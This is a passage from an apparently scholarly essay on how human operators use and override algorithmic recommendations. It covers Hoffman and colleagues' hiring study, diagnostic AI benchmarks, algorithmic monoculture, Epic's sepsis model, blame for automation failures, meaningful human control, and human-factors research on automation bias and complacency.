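In practice, the operator usually sees the algorithm's recommendation and may override it, which ought to combine the strengths of person and algorithm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested this with the records of 15 firms that bought the same job test from one supplier. The firms were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could still hire whomever they preferred.

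The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training. Locations introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while adjusting for differences between places and periods. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

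They then looked at what happened when managers departed from the ratings. They counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. The number of possible exceptions depends on the mix of applicants, so they divided the actual number by the maximum possible for each applicant pool. This rate averaged 22%.

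Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires, which suggests that they weren't making exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above that average.

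To check whether managers who made many exceptions simply had weak green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired in a later month. Green applicants hired late stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants hired late stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The difference between late greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4%, too small to be sure of. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions raised it, so managers don't appear to have been giving up length of service in return for faster workers.

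This is good evidence that these managers overrode the test too often, but not that they should never have overridden it, because the study compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, and no firm tried hiring strictly by the ratings. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after a green one turned down an offer. They warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork. The managers in the study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

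The 15 firms shared an algorithm, and on average their hires improved. That is consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, in which sharing causes a loss only when the algorithm is slightly better than the managers. It suggests that a gain in accuracy can be much larger than the loss in their worked example, which is a fraction of a percent. But the study followed only the people the firms hired, so it can't show whether the same applicants kept getting red ratings wherever they applied.

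### What a more accurate system does to the cost of an override

AI systems have since done much better than professionals on some tests of judgement. In October 2026 Microsoft's researchers published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information on request.

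According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO got 83.2% of these cases right, while generalist physicians got 36.1% even though the physicians could consult reference material. On a set of 325 more ordinary cases from emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the physicians worked alone, whereas hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists or a team. It also reports that GPT-5, one of the models that MAI-DxO uses, reached 78.9% with a short prompt and no coordination. Two hospitals that bought different diagnostic products built on GPT-5 could therefore be relying on the same model for most of what determines a diagnosis.

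A study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared OpenAI's o1 model with two physicians, using the records of real emergency patients. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* reports that o1 found the right diagnosis for 67% of patients from the information available on arrival, against 55% and 50% for the physicians. By the time patients were ready for admission, the model was right for 81% and the physicians for 79% and 70%. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and has produced much stronger models since. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) explains that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor at the bedside can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

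The more a system's accuracy exceeds its operator's, the more likely an override is to be a mistake. Suppose an operator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a system does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100. The system will be right in 24 of those and the operator in 14, so an operator who overrides the system at every disagreement will be wrong in 63% of overrides. If the system's accuracy improves to 95%, they will disagree in 32 cases, the operator will be right in only three or four, and 89% of overrides will be wrong.

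A sensible operator overrides the system only some of the time, and on a yes-or-no question this raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. That gets harder as the system's mistakes get rarer. If the system is right 80% of the time, it makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, so an operator who overrides it ten times could be right every time. If it is right 95% of the time, it makes five mistakes, so at least five of the ten overrides must be wrong.

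According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people working with a system that is better than they are usually do better than they would alone, but worse than the system would alone. The article suggests this is because people responsible for a decision feel they ought to contribute to it, and because they underestimate how good the system is, as Skitka's students did. It still opposes removing the person, because a well-designed partnership might do better than either alone.

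The calculation also assumes that the operator has no information that the system lacks. A valuer who has seen cracks in a house's walls has a good reason to reject the estimate for that house, however accurate the model is on average. A better system justifies fewer overrides overall, but an override can still be reasonable when the operator has information that wasn't in the data.

### One algorithm made from many

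Critics of monoculture value separate judgements because they contain different mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single algorithm can keep this advantage if it combines many algorithms into an "ensemble", for example by giving each candidate the average of their scores. Such an algorithm could at least reproduce the decisions that the separate algorithms would have made together. It can usually do better, because each decision can use the information available to all of them.

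They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate, with an error that had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under polyculture, each firm saw its own estimate, with a separate error of the same standard deviation. In the ensemble, all firms saw the average of those separate estimates. Firms hired the best candidates under the ensemble, slightly worse ones under polyculture, and somewhat worse ones still under ordinary monoculture. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

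Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If n estimates each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has this variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten valuers are each typically off by $30,000 and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about $9,500. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about $22,000, and even a thousand more valuers would hardly improve it, because an ensemble can't remove the error its members share. But a polyculture whose members share their errors also loses much of its advantage over a single algorithm, so correlation weakens both sides of this argument.

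Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build the ensemble. Reproducing the judgement of many hiring managers would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Combining existing algorithms is easier but still costly if each uses different data. One might need a personality test and another a social media search, and a central developer may decide that the second source adds too little to be worth collecting.

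A single algorithm may also stop learning, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If everybody chooses between two options from the same record of past results and the better option has an unlucky start, everybody abandons it and no new evidence corrects the mistake. Groups with separate records are less likely to all give up on it. In their hiring simulations, an ensemble again did well, identifying the best candidates about as reliably as separate algorithms. They add that even a shared algorithm can learn enough if some users don't strictly follow its recommendations.

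This gives overrides a value that Hoffman and colleagues' comparison leaves out. A firm that hired only green applicants would never find out how yellow ones perform, and couldn't tell if the test had gone out of date. Hiring a few yellow applicants may therefore be worthwhile even if it worsens this month's results. Choosing those few at random could provide the same information more cheaply, and would be easier to learn from than a manager's hunches.

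### Finding discrimination

Hedden and Raghavan see one clear practical advantage in a single algorithm: discrimination may be easier to detect and remove. If every firm hires from the same ranking, an investigator can examine that ranking and see directly how it affects who gets a job. With 90 algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

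A correction also reaches everyone at once. If the shared valuation model undervalues houses in one district, its developer can fix the fault for all ten valuers, whereas changing the habits of ten people means persuading each of them. But the fault affects everyone until somebody finds it, and an investigator can look for it only if the developer allows access or the law requires access.

Their argument assumes that the algorithm makes the whole decision. Where managers can override it, an audit of the algorithm covers only part of what happens to applicants. A fair ranking could lead to discriminatory hiring if managers made exceptions mainly for people like themselves. An investigator would need a record of what the algorithm recommended, what the manager did and who the applicants were. With that record, the manager's decisions would still be easier to examine than if there had been no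 recommendation to compare them with.

### The error that everyone shares

Standardising decisions removes noise but not bias. The house with subsidence is an extreme case, where all ten valuers make the same $60,000 error, so there is no noise.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the judgements are used. Suppose that, for a particular house, valuers working alone have a bias of $10,000 and noise of $30,000, while an algorithm is off by $20,000 every time. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 1,000 for a valuer (100 + 900) and 400 for the algorithm. A lender that orders one valuation should prefer the algorithm, even though it is more biased. But if the lender averages ten independent valuations, the noise part falls from 900 to 90 and the total to 190, which makes the average more accurate than the algorithm.

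Most organisations rely on one judgement per decision. An insurer normally prices a policy once and a patient may see one doctor, so there are no other judgements to average out the noise. The case for uniformity is therefore strong for decisions that stand alone, and weaker where somebody compares several judgements or a person can try elsewhere. Variation looks unfair to a customer who got the expensive quote, but it gives a second chance to an applicant whom the first employer misjudged.

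### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Using one algorithm everywhere also means assuming that if it works in one place, it will work in another. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, supplied hospitals with a model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its first version used the same fixed weights for patient data at every hospital.

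Researchers outside the company then tested it on other hospitals' patients. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in these tests, so the same product ranged from useless to fairly useful depending on the setting.

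Epic released a second version in November 2022 that uses a different statistical method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version also learns from local data. Epic therefore gave up some uniformity, because hospitals that use the new version don't all have exactly the same model.

The new version did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many false alarms. The researchers recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients, which health systems often don't do with such tools.

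A high AUC is compatible with many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. If 30 of 1,000 patients have it, a model that flags 24 of those 30 and only a tenth of the other 970 will raise 121 alerts, 97 of them false. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right four times out of five but would ignore 24 patients who needed urgent treatment. Missing a case of sepsis is plainly worse than responding to a false alarm, but counting correct overrides treats the two mistakes as equally serious.

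## The case that operators lose agency and responsibility

Some critics of automated advice think that people who rely on it can lose agency even when it is nearly always right. Nurses and doctors who follow a sepsis model's alerts, for example, may no longer be making their own judgements, but they still have to answer for what happens to the patient. A hospital would miss this loss if it judged the model only by how many patients it helps to save and how many false alarms it raises.

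### Judging, acting and answering

A recommendation can take away an operator's ability to form a judgement from reasons and to act on it, both of which are parts of agency, while leaving the operator answerable for the result.

Suppose a caseworker at a public agency decides who qualifies for a care allowance. The caseworker reads an applicant's medical letters, concludes that seizures make it unsafe for the applicant to cook, and approves the claim. If anyone challenges the decision, the caseworker can explain it.

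The agency then buys a system that scores each claim, and this applicant gets 31 out of 100, which is below the threshold. The caseworker sees no reasons for the score and can't tell whether the system took account of the seizures. Reading the letters would help, but the agency has raised the daily quota of claims because it expects the system to save time. Even a caseworker who finds time to read the letters can't act on them if only a supervisor may change the outcome. The rejection still goes out under the caseworker's name, and the caseworker has to defend it at an appeal.

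The two losses need different remedies. More time or an explanation of the score would help the caseworker form a judgement, but only permission to change the outcome would let them act on it.

All of this can happen even if the system is accurate. It may reject fewer deserving applicants than the caseworkers did, which would leave applicants as a group better off. But a rejected applicant who asks why would learn only the score, and the caseworker would risk blame for mistakes they had no way to catch.

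### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares operators who are blamed for an automated system's failures to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. These operators had limited power to prevent the failures, and blaming them protects the technology's reputation instead of a person.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

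Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found wider faults in the way the plant worked, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. She objects that the control room's designers, and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, got less of the blame even though they also had control over what happened.

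In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle soon became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

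Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot hands over on time and the pilot then fails to fly the aircraft safely, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that failed.

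Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned that something was wrong only from the patients' reports of pain. The accidents also didn't become public until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

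Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. She writes about how the public assigns blame, particularly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Errors in lending or public benefits usually come to light slowly, as the Therac-25's did, which may protect operators from blame. Sharing an algorithm could also protect them, because an investigator who saw ten valuers make the same mistake about the same house would readily suspect the model they all used. But a complaint normally concerns one report signed by one valuer, and the investigator may never see the other nine reports.

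### Whose reasons the system follows

To show that people blame the wrong person, we need an account of who should be blamed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but they think their account also applies to technologies such as self-driving cars.

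In their view, a person isn't in control of a system just because they are part of the process. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects what happens, but may have too little information and too few options to influence it meaningfully.

They set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. A system can fail this test while giving good results. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of its wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The model that valued the subsiding house at $460,000 has a similar fault. Subsidence lowers a house's value, but the model would give the same estimate with or without it.

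The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It isn't enough for two people to understand one of these each. Suppose the valuation model's developer knows that the model has no data on subsidence but assumes that checking for it is the valuers' job. The valuers know that they are responsible for their reports but think the model covers subsidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

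An organisation can't close that gap just by naming somebody as responsible. Some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so courts may find it hard to convict someone who lacked them, and a conviction might be unfair.

Under this account, users also have a duty to check, or have somebody check for them, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. Users who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for what follows. If they were not at fault, responsibility may lie with the people who built or maintained the system.

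But the account doesn't guarantee the operator any control. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead. Self-driving cars, for example, should obey traffic law and perhaps not each driver's own interpretation of it. A system for assessing benefits claims could therefore be under meaningful human control because it applies rules that a legislature made and its developers understand, even if the caseworker who signs the letters has no influence over the results. Anyone who objects to the caseworker's position has to explain why the caseworker in particular should have a say, and not only why some human should.

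### How much control people feel

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that a person can have either the feeling or the control without the other. Experiments on the sense of agency can therefore show how automation changes an operator's experience, but they can't directly measure how much agency the operator has.

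Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, or they can use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People who deliberately press a key and then hear a tone tend to judge the interval between the two as shorter than it was. If the movement was involuntary, the interval tends to seem longer. Many researchers therefore treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

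Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a simulated flying task. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise steered an aircraft away from others in its path. In the least automated version, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In later versions, the computer took over these steps one at a time, starting with the choice of heading, until the participants only watched. After each attempt, they estimated the delay before a message told them whether the manoeuvre had worked.

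With each additional step the computer took over, people perceived the delay as longer and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The amount of automation did not significantly affect their estimates of the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds.

The time estimates may not measure agency. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes shorten the estimates just as intentional actions do, so the effect may come from seeing one event as the cause of another. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments failed to separate intention from other possible causes of the effect. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) found that the effect sometimes weakened as people learned a task, although one might expect them to feel more in control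 as they improved.

This dispute affects Berberian and colleagues' result less than it might seem. People pressed the same button in three of the four versions, so a causal link between the button and the message can't by itself explain why their estimates of the delay differed. But having less to do may make a delay seem longer. The ratings are easier to interpret, since people said they had contributed less because they had done less.

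People can also feel more in control when a computer helps them. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. The researchers didn't tell them that a computer was correcting some of their error. People felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when it removed none, and the feeling began to decline only when it removed more than 90%. When the cursor ignored the joystick and followed the centre of the bar perfectly, people felt less in control than with no help.

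In Ueda and colleagues' joystick experiment, the computer helped people do what they were already trying to do, while Berberian and colleagues' computer began by taking over the decision. An operator who receives a recommendation is more like the person whose computer has chosen the heading. Even so, the joystick result is a reason not to rely on operators' own reports, because people who contributed very little to the cursor's movement still felt in control of it.

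The feeling of agency can also differ from a considered judgement about who caused something. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had 50 people play a simple online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one version, players chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both versions, the computer announced the direction aloud before the ghost moved.

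Time estimates showed binding between the key press and the computer's announcement, but not between the announcement and the ghost's movement. When the researchers asked directly, however, players who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, and players who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should encourage them to reflect on what they did, because the immediate feeling of agency may be missing. The study tested people giving instructions to a computer, though, and operators are often responding to what a computer tells them.

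Kong (2026) argues in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that researchers have concentrated on movements and their effects and have rarely measured the experience of making one's own decisions. AI suggestions might weaken that experience without changing a person's movements. This is the experience that matters most for a valuer deciding whether to accept an estimate, but Kong's proposal for measuring it still needs testing.

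### When a whole profession uses one system

The caseworker's problem could arise even if only one agency used the system. Sharing a system among agencies adds another problem, because some of the judgements it replaces are about values, and members of a profession may reasonably disagree about those.

The sepsis model that flags 24 of 30 patients with sepsis and raises 97 false alarms could use a lower threshold. It might then flag 28 of the 30 but raise 291 false alarms, nearly 50 more for each additional sepsis patient. One hospital might think this worthwhile, while another might worry that overworked nurses would start ignoring the alerts. A more accurate model would offer a better choice of thresholds, but somebody would still have to choose one.

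When hospitals make that choice separately, doctors can compare the results and argue about them. If every hospital buys the same model and keeps the vendor's setting, the vendor has made the choice for the whole profession. New doctors may never work anywhere that does it differently, and may not realise there was a choice. A doctor who disagrees also can't move to a hospital with another policy.

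Jain and colleagues provide some support for this argument, though they were writing about people who seek opportunities, not about professionals. They adopt Joseph Fishkin's view that a society should have many different values and goals, and many different authorities on what is worth pursuing and how people may get it. A profession loses some of that variety when one company's product determines what counts as good practice.

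Professions also standardise their own practice, through textbooks and guidelines, and it is no loss if everybody abandons a bad idea for good reasons. The worry is that a vendor might standardise practice without giving reasons that practitioners can challenge. One way to study how often this happens would be to ask members of a profession to explain their decisions before and after they adopt a common system, and see whether the range of explanations narrows.

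Hedden and Raghavan discuss the agency of decision subjects, so they don't answer this worry about operators. They imagine that half of all colleges accept one entrance test and half accept another. If every college then accepts both, which they treat as a move to monoculture, students can take whichever test suits them and apply anywhere. But a student willing to prepare for both tests loses the advantage of competing in two separate pools. They conclude that monoculture changes who benefits from effort rather than simply reducing agency.

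That may be right about students, but an admissions officer now has to accept one of the tests even if she thinks it is a poor guide to ability. Hedden and Raghavan also assume for most of their argument that algorithms carry out the whole hiring process, so there is no operator who could gain or lose agency.

### Choosing to delegate

People exercise agency when they decide what to delegate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of settling an important matter by tossing a coin. Someone who does this knows the result is random and can't blame the coin for it. Similarly, a valuer who has tested a model might rely on it for ordinary houses to spend more time on unusual ones. The valuer no longer judges every house separately, but has made a reasoned decision about when to trust the model and can defend that decision.

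*AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI, adds that delegating more to machines doesn't have to reduce people's agency, because AI can help them do more, better and faster. For example, a rural doctor who relies on a good system for part of the diagnosis might be able to treat patients who would otherwise have to travel to a specialist.

The reply works only if the operator had a choice. If a valuer's head office bought the model, and the valuer can neither test it nor stop using it, then the head office did the delegating and, by the logic of the coin toss, should answer for the result. Even when the valuer did choose freely, that choice can become less genuine if they later lose the skill to tell whether the model is still reliable.

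One reply is that professional discretion is meant to benefit the client but has often served the professional better. It lets a surgeon paid per operation find reasons to operate, and lets a valuer please a lender who wants the loan to go through. Discretion can also lead to bad decisions when no one has bad motives. The managers who most often overrule a hiring test may make worse hires, as Hoffman and colleagues found, and a defendant gains nothing from a judge's freedom to give a sentence years longer than a colleague would.

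This is a good argument against protecting discretion for its own sake. An applicant for a care allowance has a stronger claim to a correct decision than the caseworker has to an interesting job. But the argument doesn't justify leaving the caseworker answerable for the decision. If an agency removes the caseworker's judgement because the system's is better, the agency has decided to rely on the system and should itself explain and defend the results.

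## The human-factors case that reliance depends on task and design

When a public agency buys a system to score claims and then raises its caseworkers' daily quota, many caseworkers will stop reading claimants' medical letters. Human-factors researchers would expect this of almost anyone in the job, because they see over-reliance as a predictable response to how work is organised. They look for causes in the workload, the software and the effort of checking before they blame the operator's character. If they are right, the same caseworker might accept a wrong score on a busy day and catch it on a quiet one, and the agency could reduce over-reliance by changing the job.

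### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead operators to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse is when designers automate a task, and managers introduce the result, without properly considering how people will perform afterwards.

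In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use "misuse" to describe people unintentionally violating a system's assumptions. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their examples of disuse include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

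Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the problem is. For example, two wards might use the same sepsis model with the same settings. If one in five alerts is real on a ward where 30 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, only about one in 40 will be real on a ward where three in 1,000 have it. Nurses on the second ward therefore have much more reason to ignore the alerts.

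Abuse tends to leave the operator with whatever tasks the designers didn't automate. It can also cause misuse and disuse. A caseworker who accepts a wrong score without reading the letters has misused the system, but the agency made this likely by raising the quota. The framework therefore directs attention to the designers and managers who, in Elish's account, often escape their share of the blame.

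Parasuraman and Riley are cautious about predicting what a particular operator will do. Trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but these factors interact and individuals differ widely. It is therefore safer to predict over-reliance across a department than in any one person.

### Matching trust to the system

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so it can change without trust changing, and the reverse is also true. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, while a caseworker may doubt a score but accept it because the queue is long. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do with its advice.

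Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse. But trust can be right on average and still be wrong in nearly every case. If a valuation model is excellent on modern flats and poor on old farmhouses, a valuer who trusts it moderately for everything will check too many flats and too few farmhouses.

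Lee and See also use "resolution" for how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes, and "specificity" for how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or its ability at a particular time. A valuer whose trust had high resolution and specificity would trust the model for the flats, distrust it for the farmhouses, and become more wary when the market moved suddenly.

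To do that, the valuer needs the right information, which Lee and See sort into performance (the system's record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A valuer who knows only that the last 50 estimates were good has no particular reason to doubt the next one, but one who also knows that the model has no data on subsidence can doubt its estimate for a cracked house before it has ever misvalued one.

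People also form an opinion of a system before they have used it. Reputation and gossip influence how much newcomers trust someone they have never dealt with, and Lee and See think the same may be true of automation, though they found very little research on it. This could matter a great deal when a whole profession uses one product. A valuer's colleagues would all have opinions about the same model, and one notorious mistake could make hundreds of valuers distrust it at once, including those who value the kinds of property it handles well.

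### Where attention goes

People who know that a system makes mistakes still fail to catch them, so trust alone doesn't explain the failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The manual tasks won't get done without the operator, while the automated one seems to run on its own, so the operator pays less attention to it.

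The same shift can produce a commission error even when the operator checks. A valuer may look at a crack in the inspection photographs and not take in what it means, because the estimate makes the value seem settled.

Experience can strengthen the habit of accepting advice unchecked, because each time nothing bad happens, checking seems less necessary. A failure gives the operator a reason to start checking again, but only if the operator finds out about it. A valuer may not learn that an estimate was wrong until the house sells years later, if at all, and until then every unchecked estimate seems to have been right.

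Some researchers think complacency and automation bias need separate explanations. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a system had worked correctly many times, and linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. An operator might cope well with one of these failures and badly with the other, so a test that uses only missing advice may reveal little about how people respond to incorrect advice.

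Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, if that task is mentally demanding, so competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation either. The harder it is to check that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Romeo and Conti also describe a general tendency to save mental effort, which would lead people to accept a ready answer even when they have time to spare.

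These explanations imply different changes to the job. A smaller quota should help a caseworker who has the medical letters but no time to read them. It would help less for a doctor who has only one scan to examine and no independent way to check the system's reading.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

The best-known experiment on complacency compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of these the participants caught.

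Reliability meant the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

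This result supports the human-factors view, because people who could detect the failures well stopped doing so when they also had to fly the aircraft. It doesn't show that high reliability is worse than low reliability, since the main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and a consistently poor routine also counted as constant.

There is still good reason to expect people to miss a larger share of a system's failures as those failures become rarer. Suppose a proper check of a valuation takes half an hour. A valuer who checks every estimate will find a serious error every two and a half hours on average if one estimate in five is seriously wrong, but only every 50 hours if one in 100 is. The valuer also has other work to do, and a model's steady performance gives no sign of when a check is needed.

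A lower detection rate may still leave fewer errors if the model is more accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors in 1,000 estimates and valuers catch 80 of them, leaving 20. If a better model makes only 10 and valuers catch two, eight remain. The detection rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, but clients are better off. The fall also doesn't prove that the valuers are complacent, because a more reliable system warrants fewer checks, and how many fewer depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

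Hiring suspicious people may not solve the problem. Lee and See describe a related experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes to automation detected 53.4% of failures when reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say that this needs more research.

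A system can also get worse gradually, without an obvious breakdown. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points, and nobody told the participants. How far reliability had to fall before people reported a problem depended on how long they had been monitoring the aid.

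Chance makes small declines in an aid's reliability hard to see. If an aid slips from 90% to 85%, an operator should expect 15 errors in the next 100 cases instead of 10. But an aid that was still 90% reliable would make 15 or more errors about 7% of the time by chance, and the operator may not discover every error. Operators who share an algorithm can detect a decline more easily if they also share their records. Ten operators with 100 cases each would expect 150 errors in total instead of 100, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

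### How much of the work the computer does

Romeo and Conti list four stages of a decision that automation can support: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A hospital system could collect a patient's readings, estimate the risk of sepsis, recommend antibiotics and start the infusion. The computer can do more or less of the work at each stage. When selecting a treatment, it might list several options, recommend one, go ahead unless a doctor objects, or go ahead without asking.

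Researchers generally count a system as more automated if it takes over later stages or does more within a stage, but they can't always rank two systems this way. For example, it isn't obvious whether a computer that does all the analysis but leaves the choice to the doctor is more automated than one that does half the analysis and half the choosing.

In a debate about the practical value of this research, Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared people's performance with different degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether one quantity tends to rise or fall as another rises. People tended to perform better with more automation while the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but worse when it broke down and they had to take over (an average of −0.34 across nine).

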